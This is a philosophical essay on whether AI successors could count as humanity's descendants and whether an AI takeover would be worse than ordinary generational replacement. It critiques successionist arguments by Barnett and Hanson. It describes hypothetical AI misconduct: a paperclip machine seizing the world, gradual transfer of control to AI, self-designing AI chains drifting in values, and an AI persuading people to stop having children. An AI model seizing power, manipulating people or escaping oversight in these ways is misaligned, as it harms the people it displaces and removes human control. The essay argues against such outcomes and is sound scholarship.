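*A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (Ghiselin, 1974) helps to separate descent from resemblance. It argues that a species is an individual thing rather than a kind of thing. Gold is a kind because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. On Ghiselin's view, a species is more like a firm, which has a history and is made up of particular people, and you are a part of *Homo sapiens* rather than an example of it.

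Hull (1978) developed this idea in *A Matter of Individuality*, arguing that a species can play its part in evolution only if it is a historical entity that exists at a particular time and place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason is that selection can make a rare trait common only if one generation passes it to the next, which requires an unbroken causal connection between them. Belonging to a species therefore depends on descent, much like belonging to a family. Your son's best friend may look exactly like him without being related to you.

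Crane (2004), in *On the Metaphysics of Species*, describes a dispute about beings that are genetically indistinguishable from humans but that scientists make without using any human DNA. The philosopher Stephen Schwartz held that we would count them as *Homo sapiens*. Hull's view implies that we shouldn't, because most taxonomists require the members of a group to share a common origin. Crane thinks that Hull's side has shown less than it claims. A species needs connected generations to evolve, but it doesn't follow that it needs them to be a species, just as a car needs fuel to move but is still a car without it. She also doubts that biologists' practice can settle the matter, since the same set of genes is so unlikely to evolve twice that they have never had to decide such a case.

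If Hull is right, no amount of resemblance to humans could make an AI part of *Homo sapiens*. Being made by someone would not in itself exclude it, since a child conceived in a laboratory dish is clearly part of the human line because its DNA comes from two people. Membership depends on the right kind of connection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the connections that selection needs as "genetic or otherwise". Hanson can therefore say that AIs belong to a broader human lineage, held together by teaching as well as birth.

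Hull took a similar step when he applied the theory to science. In his model, scientific theories also form lineages. *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages* describes one consequence as unsettling: where a concept came from matters more to its identity than what it is like. If the same holds for cultures, an AI that learned from us would belong to our cultural lineage even if it later rejected everything we value, much as a heretic belongs to the history of a church. This would support premise 3, but only by making descent compatible with the loss of everything people hoped to pass on.

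### How little DNA distant ancestors leave

Someone who finds cultural descent too loose may prefer to rely on DNA, but that connection fades quickly. The geneticist Graham Coop explains why in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). Your ancestors double in number with each generation you go back, so you had 2^*k* of them *k* generations ago, if we ignore marriages between relatives. But you inherit your DNA in chunks, and the number of chunks grows much more slowly. Apart from the sex chromosomes, you receive 22 chromosomes from each parent, and each generation adds about 33 breaks. The DNA you got from your mother therefore traces back to about 22 + 33(*k* − 1) chunks, spread over 2^(*k*−1) ancestors on her side. Once there are far more ancestors than chunks, most of those ancestors must have contributed none of this DNA.

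If the chunks fall roughly at random, the expected number of ancestors who gave you any of this DNA is

2^*k* × (1 − e^(−(22 + 33(*k* − 1)) / 2^(*k*−1)))

Fourteen generations ago, or about 390 years at 28 years to a generation, you had 16,384 ancestors. The DNA you inherited from your mother came from 8,192 of them in 451 chunks, an average of 0.055 chunks each. Each ancestor therefore had about a 95% chance of passing no DNA to you. Only about 878 of the 16,384, or 5%, are your genetic ancestors.

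In *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), Coop traces one person's ancestry through a single line of fathers. From the man six generations back, the descendant has only two small pieces of DNA, on chromosomes 5 and 13, apart from the Y chromosome if the descendant is male. The man happened to inherit both pieces from his mother, so a female descendant would have none of his father's DNA, and a male descendant would have only the Y chromosome.

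The same arithmetic applies to the future. A descendant fourteen generations from now, related to you through a single line, has about a 95% chance of having none of your DNA, apart from any on the sex chromosomes. After 25,000 generations, when our descendants might be a new species, any given descendant will almost certainly have no DNA from any given person alive today. DNA can still connect whole populations, because later people will get nearly all of theirs from someone alive today, unless engineers replace it. But it would be odd to care less about a particular great-great-grandchild after a test showed that, by chance, they had inherited none of your DNA. If people care about distant descendants because of a family tie, that tie must be the chain of parents and children, whether or not any DNA has been passed down.

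### Five cases

So far "descent" has covered at least three relations. Genetic descent requires copies of human DNA. Causal descent requires only that humans brought the successor into existence, by birth or by manufacture. Cultural descent requires that the successor learned from humans, whether it learned only facts and skills or took on their values too. The cases below include successors that meet some of these requirements but not others. The last case is a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

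| Case | Genetic descent | Causal descent | Cultural descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted child | Yes, but not from the adoptive parents | Yes, through the birth parents | Yes, largely from the adoptive parents |
| Heavily engineered child | In part | Yes | Yes, if people raise the child |
| Uploaded mind | No, though it copies a brain that human DNA helped to build | Yes, from one particular person | Yes |
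| Language model trained on human writing | No | Yes | Knowledge, yes; values, uncertain |
| Paperclip machine | No | Yes | Knowledge, probably; values, no |

People who call AIs our children often cite adoption, which shows that parents can love a child who has none of their DNA. But most adoptive parents love a baby before it has learned anything from them, so passing on their culture can't be the reason they love it. They have taken in someone who already exists and needs looking after.

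The example of an engineered child supports Hanson's argument better. In *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (2024), Hanson observes that people have become more "artificial" as they have learned to design more parts of themselves. Imagine that engineers replace one per cent of an embryo's DNA with sequences that no human has ever had, then half, then all of it. If a woman carries the child and a family raises it, there is no obvious percentage at which it stops being theirs. Neither natural conception nor human DNA seems essential. That leaves birth and a childhood among people who care for the child, both of which a language model lacks.

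An uploaded mind would be a working copy of someone's brain on a computer. In the essay on reasonable fears, Hanson says he sees such copies as far more "human" than other kinds of AI. This is hard to explain if descent is what matters, because by his definition both are literally our descendants. He seems to care about how much of a human being gets passed on, as his critics do.

The language model poses a problem for those critics. It has learned from more of our books than any person could read, while a human born 700,000 years from now may know none of our languages, laws or songs. If cultural closeness alone made someone our heir, today's language model would have a better claim than that human. Anyone who thinks the human has the better claim has to point to something besides culture, such as the unbroken chain of parents raising children, or the human's capacity to feel pleasure and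 pain.

To take over the world, the paperclip machine would need to know chemistry, engineering and how to persuade people, and it would probably learn all three from us. Humans would have built and taught it, so it would be our causal descendant and, in its knowledge, our cultural one. Yet it would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, and hardly anyone would take comfort in being related to it. Descent that gives people a reason to accept a successor must exclude this machine, so it must require more than being built and taught by humans. Whether future AIs would meet that requirement depends on what they value, and perhaps on whether they can feel anything, neither of which follows from their having come from us.

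## Which successors would count as humanity surviving

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't define extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argues that some of the notable signatories would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as the right kind of being took its place. Someone who wants our species to last could sign the same statement while hoping for a very different future.

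Torres uses three terms to separate these hopes. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears for good. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successor. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If genetically engineered people gradually replaced everyone else, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. If the paperclip machine killed everyone, that wouldn't be final extinction either, because the machine would be a successor. But almost everyone would call it normative extinction, and many of the people Torres criticizes would find it no better than an empty universe.

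Whether a normative extinction has happened depends on who is judging. A believer who thinks our successors ought to worship God might call a world of kind and happy atheists a normative extinction. So when someone claims that our distant descendants "will not be us", we need to know whether that person is predicting a change of species or the loss of something he or she values.

### Competing definitions of humanity

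The narrowest definition equates humanity with *Homo sapiens*. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on the survival of the human species because it is a fairly concrete goal that most people agree is important. This definition works well for planning research on the dangers of the next century, when natural evolution won't have time to produce a new species. Over longer periods it gives odd results, because humanity could end through pseudoextinction, by gradually evolving into another species, without anyone noticing.

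Nick Bostrom defines humanity much more widely, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, combines this with a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if it once had members and later has none. An AI that killed everyone would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so on these definitions humanity would not have gone extinct. This sounds absurd, but Bostrom can still call the event a catastrophe. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. On his view, the paperclip machine would be a catastrophe because it would destroy that potential.

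In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also counts new kinds of beings as part of humanity, but only if they are moral agents. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which he says this focus is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. A machine that could recite every moral argument but never acted on one would presumably not be part of humanity in Ord's sense.

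In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises the definition. Humanity will end at some point, if only because the universe will eventually become unable to support life, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. If our descendants evolved into a distinct species, that in itself would be no cause for concern. Replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe either, "from the impartial point of view", provided that the AIs had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She doesn't require anyone to stay on Earth, since people could live equally well elsewhere, but she doesn't think the survival of unrelated aliens would make up for our loss. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

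Greaves then finds this definition too narrow for her purpose because it leaves out disasters such as a permanent world dictatorship. She also notes that a takeover by AIs that felt nothing might not be an existential catastrophe if those AIs went on to create many other beings with good lives. Her concern is how well the future goes for whoever lives in it, so a change of species doesn't trouble her.

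An impartial test may leave out most of what people care about. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, coming from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. This doesn't make the species boundary important, though, because people would be attached to their children and their work even if biologists classed those children as a new species.

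Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, builds her definition from imaginary cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity does not survive in any of these cases, even though *Homo sapiens* does. This suggests that humanity consists of what people can do and enjoy, in which case it could continue without people, since conscious AIs or uploaded minds could make discoveries, write music and live well. Finneron-Burns rejects that result and defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing".

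The requirement of flourishing is hard to accept. If a dictatorship made everyone miserable for a century and then fell, it would be more natural to say that humanity had survived a terrible century than that it had ended and later begun again. Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that flourishing gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is, and this seems the better view. She also objects that if humanity just means all humans together, it is unclear whether one survivor, two or three would keep it going. But her own definition is vague in the same way, since nobody can say exactly how much culture or flourishing is enough.

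The definitions give the following answers about whether humanity survives in each of five cases. No humans are left in the last two.

| Who is left | *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of a new species with minds like ours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Humans who can no longer reason | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | No |
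| Humans who are all miserable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious AIs that respond to moral reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paperclip machine that feels nothing | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The first row is a problem for the indifference argument. On the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, descendants of a new species would still be humanity, so evolution would not replace humanity and premise 2 would be false. A successionist can use one of these definitions to count AIs as part of humanity, but can't then add that humanity is doomed to be replaced anyway. To keep premise 2, they need a stricter definition, such as *Homo sapiens* only, and then they have to explain why anything important ends when humanity in that sense does.

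### What kind of thing we are

Most of these definitions depend on what their proponents value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli starts instead by asking what kind of thing each of us is. He assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own.

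Sauchelli argues that people who warn that AI could wipe us out need a definition of "us" that includes some of our evolved descendants but excludes dangerous AIs. If it included those AIs, we would count as having survived even if one of them killed every human. He imagines that environmental damage leads to inherited changes so large that biologists rightly recognize a new species. Its members can enjoy most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Sauchelli suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct.

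To include these descendants, he defines a property called H. A being has H if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another kind of biological organism that is properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation can involve culture as well as ancestry, so the definition might require descendants to be able to appreciate and develop what we have made. H excludes ordinary AIs because they are not organisms. That meets the challenge, but a successionist will ask why being an organism should matter, and the answer depends on what kind of thing we are.

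According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so you could go on existing in a permanent coma. A version that Sauchelli calls H-animalism allows for evolution by saying that we are organisms of *Homo sapiens* or of some properly related species. On this view, no machine without a living body could be one of us, however conscious or kind it was. If such machines took over and wiped us out, it would be an existential catastrophe for us even if they lived wonderful lives.

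People who gradually become artificial are a problem for H-animalism. Suppose the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological material. They might later return to biological bodies. An H-animalist has to say that humanity went extinct during the replacement, because the original organisms did not survive it. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree.

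Those people may prefer the psychological approach, on which each of us is a mind or a self. Imaginary brain transplants are used to support it. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people think you would wake up in the new body. On this approach, H is something we happen to have and might be able to lose without ceasing to exist. Transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads therefore can't use H to define who would be lost in an extinction. The approach also adds to the usual list of dangers, because an event that wiped everyone's memories might end us even if every body stayed healthy.

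Whether an AI could be one of us depends on what a mind needs. If consciousness requires a biological nervous system, digital AIs are excluded. According to functionalism, a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. If that is right, AIs with the right kind of mental life might be some of us, and whether it would be a catastrophe for them to outlive *Homo sapiens* might depend largely on how it happened. Sauchelli contrasts the violent destruction of humans with a case in which AIs try to save humans from an environmental disaster and fail. He doubts that any present AI is one of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that AIs could deserve moral recognition without being part of humanity, as at least some animals do.

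Sauchelli shows why people who agree about every fact of a takeover might still disagree about whether "we" survived it. But a theory of what each of us is doesn't settle who belongs with us. Your great-granddaughter won't be the same organism as you or have your memories. Continuity of memories and plans would connect an AI to its own past, not to ours. If functionalism is true, an AI might be the same kind of thing as we are, but so might a conscious alien, and nobody thinks humanity would survive because aliens did. Sauchelli treats "us" as you, me and everyone else added together, and hardly anyone in that sum will be alive in a hundred years. To include future people, he needs a relation between different individuals. The definition of H requires them to be "properly related", but neither animalism nor the psychological approach explains what that means.

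Finneron-Burns thinks the missing relation is kinship. Using a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that it may matter to us that humans make art and discoveries, even if it might make no difference to the universe which species does. Sauchelli replies that this kinship can guide choices such as public policy only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter. People who simply prefer their own kind may deny that they owe anyone such a reason. Even so, we can't use kinship to decide where humanity ends, because people feel it towards different things. One person might feel it for an uploaded sister but not for a stranger's engineered child, while another might feel the opposite.

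### Parfit's spectrum

Perhaps the question of whether humanity has survived doesn't always have an answer. Derek Parfit argued for a similar view about individual people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a range of operations on himself. At one end, the surgeons do nothing. At the other, they destroy his brain and body and use new matter to build a copy of the actress Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. In between, they replace more and more of his cells with cells like hers, so that the person who wakes up is less like Parfit and more like Garbo in both body and mind.

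Parfit survives at the first end of the range and not at the other. It is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells somewhere in between would make the difference between life and death, and no experiment could reveal where the line was. He concluded that in the middle of the range, the question "Would that person be me?" is empty. If we knew which cells the surgeons had replaced, and everything about the resulting person's memories and character, there would be no further fact to discover.

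Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, since they are two different people, and he has no more claim to be one than the other. So it seems he has not survived as either. But if only one half had been transplanted successfully, he would have survived, and the success of the second transplant can't make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological connection between him and the people who wake up, whether or not we call either of them Parfit.

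The same reasoning works for populations. We can imagine a range of populations that might live on Earth a thousand years from now, from people much like us to machines that have nothing in common with us. The populations in between keep less and less of our bodies, affections, languages and aims. Humanity has survived at the first end and not at the other, but nobody could point to the last population in which it had survived. Once we know how much of each a population has kept, asking whether it is really still humanity is asking how to use a word. This is easier to accept for populations than for persons, because many people believe that they have a soul, which either survives an operation or doesn't, but few believe that humanity has one. Parfit compared persons to nations and clubs, whose existence consists in facts about their members and what they do.

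The case of division also carries over to humanity. If humanity split into two posthuman species on different planets, as Sandberg thinks it might, we might not know which to call humanity. But if each kept as much of human life as a single successor would have kept, we would lose nothing by not having an answer.

What later people know of earlier ones and carry on from them is the closest thing a population has to memory. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die. She also describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from nothing, without knowing that anyone came before it. Frick thinks the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

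The analogy between persons and populations fails in one important way, because Parfit was asking what a person has reason to want for herself, and nobody lives on in a later population, however closely it resembles their own. If AIs killed everyone but preserved our literature and sense of humour, they might be strongly connected to us, but eight billion people would still have died.

### A continuous line with little in common

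Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still holding an earlier belief. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember nothing of being four, but she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back to early childhood. She is continuous with the child even though few direct links remain.

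A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can come in a population. Suppose that each generation keeps 99% of the values it inherits, that it loses the rest at random, and that lost values never return. After *n* generations, the share of the original values that remains is

0.99^*n*

If each generation lost 1% of its parents' values, only half of the original values would remain after 69 generations, or about 1,900 years at 28 years per generation. Less than 1% would remain after 500 generations, or 14,000 years. Each generation would still share 99% of its values with its parents, so there would be no sudden break. The 1% figure is invented, and the model is too simple because values can return and some may last as long as people do. For example, a population that stopped caring for its babies would not have a next generation.

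An unbroken human line doesn't guarantee that our distant descendants will share anything we care about, though people who reject AIs as heirs often appeal to it. Parfit thought that connectedness matters as well as continuity, so we could reasonably care less about our own distant future. If the same holds for populations, an AI civilization that kept our friendships, science and sense of justice might have a stronger claim on our concern than biological descendants who kept none of them. It is uncertain whether any real AI would keep them.

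### When acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result

A defender of gradual change might argue that children are acceptable successors to their parents in every generation, so the last generation must be an acceptable successor to the first. This argument has the same form as the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step would show that a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is clearly false, even if nobody can say which grain made the difference.

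The puzzle of the heap arises only because a word is vague. But small steps can also add up to a real loss, as in the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems a bargain. By the end he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

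The self-torturer's mistake is to compare each setting only with the one before. A generation that compares its children only with itself can make the same mistake. It may be right that the latest change is trivial and still not notice how much has been lost since its great-grandparents' time. The self-torturer would do best to stop after he has earned a good deal of money but before the pain is serious. Any exact stopping point will look arbitrary, because one more step would do no noticeable harm, but he still has good reason to choose one.

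People could also give up control to AI systems one step at a time. They might let the systems plan bus routes, then choose whom to hire, then write budgets and finally draft laws. Each step would save time and seem only slightly riskier than the last. Even if everyone agreed to every step, it isn't clear that they would have agreed to transfer control, since nobody asked them about that. If they would have refused the whole transfer had they foreseen it, it is hard to call it a true handover.

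### Whether each generation's approval is enough

Some opponents of replacement by AI accept that humanity may eventually change beyond recognition, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next, so that nobody is replaced at any particular moment. They compare this to our evolution from apes, but those apes didn't endorse their descendants, so the comparison supports only the requirement of gradual descent.

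The condition identifies something wrong with a takeover, because people who suddenly lose control to machines have no chance to approve or refuse. But it is too strict for ordinary life. Parents often disapprove of their children's religion or politics, sometimes for good reasons, and nobody thinks this makes the children illegitimate heirs.

It is also too weak. Suppose parents can choose how deeply their children will be able to grieve. The first generation has seen people ruined by bereavement and chooses slightly less grief for its children. Those children find their parents' mourning a little excessive and choose slightly less again. Forty generations later, after about 1,100 years, a couple whose daughter has died feel mildly disappointed and go back to work the next morning. Every generation meant well and endorsed the next, but the first would be horrified, because it wanted to spare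 people some pain and never wanted them to stop minding when a child died.

So the first generation could abhor the last even if every generation endorsed the next. Similarly, each population in a chain can be able to interbreed with its neighbours even if the two at the ends cannot interbreed with each other. The standard of judgement also changes. By the thirtieth generation, the people deciding whether to reduce grief further have already lost most of theirs, so they are poor judges of its worth.

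A single life can contain the same conflict. Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and asks her to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. In middle age, content with the person he has become, he changes his mind and asks her to release him. Parfit thought the nobleman's wife could reasonably believe that only the young man could have released her from the promise.

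The earlier view isn't always the better one. An eighteenth-century slave trader might have been disgusted to learn that his descendants would marry the descendants of his captives, but that is no reason to regret the marriages. If the first generation is horrified by the fortieth, one of them may be mistaken, and we need to look at their reasons to find out which. It helps to ask whether the change is an endorsed change, meaning one the earlier people would accept if they fully understood it. The slave trader might give up some of his objections if he understood what his captives had suffered. The first generation in the example of grief might understand everything about the fortieth and still reject it, in which case forty endorsed changes would together produce a change that is not endorsed.

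A stricter rule could require the approval of every earlier generation, but that would give a veto to the most intolerant of our ancestors, most of whom are dead and can't learn anything new. Under a more workable rule, each generation would consider where a series of changes is heading, keep good records of how earlier people lived and what they cared about, and avoid changes that its descendants couldn't undo. People who could still read old elegies and restore their capacity for grief would have some protection against losing it by accident, though they might read the elegies, feel nothing and decide not to restore it.

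A chain of endorsements can also run through machines. People might carefully test an AI system and willingly put it in charge of designing the next one. Each system might then endorse its successor, and the tenth might care only about paperclips. If the condition requires only that each member of the chain endorse the next, it rules out a sudden seizure of power but allows this outcome. To rule this out too, people would have to ask what the later systems will value and whether anyone will be able to stop them.

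### What follows if they are not us

If a population changes enough, it eventually becomes reasonable to say that it is no longer us. Whether it is still us depends partly on what has changed. On Ord's definition, descendants with gills and a sense of justice would still be humanity. People who think that love or freedom is essential to humanity might say that humanity had not survived in descendants who looked exactly like us but had lost both. Great change alone doesn't establish premise 2, and for a long part of the transition the premise may be neither true nor false.

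Even if our descendants will be a new species, that isn't a reason to be indifferent to an AI takeover. Suppose one population of distant descendants has lost the ability to be cruel and another has lost the ability to love. They might be equally different from us, and we might decide that neither is us, but almost everyone would hope for the first. Likewise, even if neither our descendants nor AIs would be us, it still matters what each would be like and whether people had to die to make room for them.

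## Replacement by children and replacement by AI

Barnett thinks an AI takeover would have more in common with the ordinary change of generations than with an asteroid that killed everyone. He argued in 2025 that each generation controls the world for a time, then disappears entirely and leaves it to people who did not exist before. If AIs replaced humans, one intelligent group would again die out while another carried on civilization.

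The comparison is the most direct defence of premise 4, that nothing else about a takeover makes it worse than the replacement that would happen anyway. Barnett doesn't take the comparison that far. He says that the death of every human being would be a devastating tragedy, and that he doesn't want AIs to replace him or anyone else by force. But he thinks the tragedy would be the deaths of eight billion individuals, and that the end of the species would add little to it. So the comparison depends heavily on how one population replaces another.

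### The values of the living and the values of humanity

Barnett made up the word "shumanity" for all the humans now alive, and kept "humanity" for all the humans who could ever exist. Shumanity will be gone in a little over a century whatever happens, and he says its particular values will go with it. Replacement by AIs would end those values too, so he doesn't think it would obviously be much worse than replacement by our descendants.

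Critics who debated Barnett online thought he was exaggerating what an ordinary change of generation destroys. One replied that people share a huge fraction of their values with the next generation because they share genes and a culture. Parents never pass on everything they care about, but that is no reason to accept losing nearly all of it. Barnett answered that he meant the AIs that companies will actually build, which learn from human writing and human trainers, and that their values might not be so distant from ours. This is a factual disagreement that an analogy can't settle.

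Barnett's comparison also treats a value as lost when the person who held it dies. Suppose a woman spends her life protecting a forest that she wants to outlive her. If her granddaughter looks after it once she is gone, she gets what she wanted. Her death and the felling of the forest are separate losses, and an ordinary change of generation makes only her death certain.

The same critic argued that living people have no right to give the next generation's influence away to AI systems, because the two generations are in a kind of trade. People inherit debts and promises from those who came before them and make new ones that their children will have to keep. For example, a government that borrows money for thirty years is counting on taxpayers who are now toddlers. The critic thought we owe much less to people in the very distant future, with whom we hardly trade at all. If that's right, a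 takeover in the next few decades would break promises to children who are already born, which the slow evolution of a new species over 25,000 generations would not do.

### How one generation gives way to the next

The clearest difference is in when and why people die. Barnett uses a figure of about 68 million deaths a year over the next decade. At that rate, it would take 120 years for as many people to die as are alive now. If the average person has forty years left, a takeover that killed everyone in a week would deprive them of about 330 billion years of life in total. Many of the dead would be small children. Most people also think that killing someone is a wrong as well as a loss, whereas nobody wrongs an old man who dies of heart failure.

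Barnett weighs these deaths against those that faster medical progress might prevent, so he opposes a long pause that would cut the risk only slightly. If AI would otherwise prevent all 68 million deaths a year, a pause benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. The critic to whom he made this argument expected a larger reduction. Barnett's assumption about medicine is also generous, since no technology would prevent every death from the day it arrived. In any case, his calculation doesn't support the indifference conclusion, because it depends on counting every death in a takeover at full weight.

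An ordinary generation also leaves the world to its own children, but nobody would have children after a takeover that killed or sterilized everyone. One critic compared humanity to a couple deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would be harmed by never existing, but the couple wants the baby and would lose something if they couldn't have one. The critic also mentioned *Children of Men*, a film in which humanity becomes infertile and people despair even though the infertility kills nobody.

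Barnett doubts that most people care much about this. If they did, he says, they would save most of their income for future generations, whereas they spend it on themselves and their own children. But saving is a poor test, because one person's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity continues, and parents who expect their grandchildren to be richer have little reason to make large sacrifices for them. Raising children is also the main way that people provide for the next generation, and many parents spend more on it than on anything except housing.

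Barnett's thought experiment on the same point compares two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of biological humans takes over. He suspects most people would choose the first, and he is probably right, but that choice only shows that people care more about escaping torture than about having human successors. A test of whether they care about human successors at all would give everyone the same hundred good years in both futures and ask whether aliens or their own grandchildren should come next. Probably few people would be indifferent.

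Lack of consent can't by itself make a change of generation illegitimate, because every generation takes over without the consent of the one before. Nobody asks a seventy-year-old whether she minds that people born after 2000 will soon run her country. But young people don't wrong her by being born and growing up, and she can choose many of the steps by which she gives up control, such as having children, retiring, selling her shop or voting for a younger candidate. An AI that seized power, by contrast, would be doing something to her that it could have refrained from doing.

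Those steps also take a long time. Children are born helpless, and adults feed them, teach them and make their decisions for about twenty years. By the time a daughter could push her parents aside, they have had decades to influence her and she has usually come to love them. Because grandparents, parents and children live at the same time, power passes between people who know one another. Developers, however, can train an AI system in months and then run millions of copies of it, and the system may be better than its teachers at many things from the start. There is still some overlap, since people already work with AI systems every day. People could lengthen it by slowing down AI development, which would make the change more like children replacing their parents.

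The old also have protection that doesn't depend on love. They own property, draw pensions and can call the police. Younger people have a selfish reason to keep these arrangements, because they expect to be old themselves. AIs don't age in this way, so they would need some other reason to respect the rights of people who had stopped being useful to them.

Hanson answers that human descendants might displace their elders too. If technology and culture speed up as much as he expects, people may live to see descendants who are far more capable than they are, share few of their values, and might not leave them in peace. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the danger comes only from machines. But a wrong doesn't become acceptable because someone else might also commit it. A man who learned that his grandchildren were planning to kill him for his house would still want to keep burglars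 out. Hanson's scenario gives people a reason to better protect the old against every kind of powerful newcomer.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates two things that might be bad about a takeover that kills everyone. One is the process of going extinct, with whatever pain and early death it involves. The other is the state of being extinct, in which there are no more humans. Similarly, a person may dread dying painfully without minding the thought of being dead, or may dread both.

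Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, matters about it.

On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process that brings it about, so if everyone freely decided not to have children and lived out their lives, nothing bad would have happened. Torres, who holds a view of this kind with some qualifications, imagines an extremely persuasive AI that convinces everyone, through good arguments and without coercion, that it is wrong to have children. Humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection. If the AI used drones and engineered diseases instead, the same theorist would call it the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could kill so many people.

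If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, with no warning, equivalence theorists might disagree among themselves. Followers of Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. Most people, however, think a painless murder still harms the victim. Torres adds that a slower extinction might involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

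Further-loss views hold that the state of being extinct is also bad. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than that between the first and the second, because only the third would end human history. Some supporters count the loss of happy future lives. Others think of unfinished science, or of the music and jokes that depend on there being people. The philosopher Günther Anders thought the dead would suffer a second death, since no one would be left to remember them. On these views, extinction would be terrible even if it were voluntary. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

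Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or people do so much damage to nature. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. One fringe environmental group has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered viruses. Most pro-extinctionists, however, would regard an extermination by AI as horrific while it was happening, but think the world better off afterwards. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres distinguishes these pessimists from people in Silicon Valley who want our species to disappear because something more intelligent will take its place.

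Torres mostly discusses an AI that leaves nothing of moral value behind. The last column of this table extends the three views to the case successionists have in mind, where the AIs that replace us have good lives.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | AI kills everyone and conscious AIs flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the killing | Just as bad, for the same reason |
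| Further-loss | Very bad | Very bad, mainly because of what is lost afterwards | Very bad, though the AIs might make up for some of the later loss |
| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing | Horrific killing, then an improvement | Horrific killing, then it depends on whether the AIs suffer or do damage |

None of these views supports indifference to a takeover that kills people. Further-loss theorists might disagree about the last column, because an AI civilization could carry on our science and remember our dead. Barnett thinks an AI civilization might well be as valuable as a human one, which amounts to saying that most of the further loss would not occur. An equivalence theorist, by contrast, can condemn the killing without knowing what the AIs would be like.

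Equivalence views do support the indifference argument in one case. If nobody died early and nobody was forced into anything, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with machines replacing humanity. The only question left would be whether people had really agreed to it.

### Fitness to inherit and the right to take

In 1882 a teenager in New York State named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate but might have changed the will. Elmer was the rightful heir, and he might have managed the farm well. In 1889 the state's highest court ruled that he could not inherit, because nobody should profit from their own crime.

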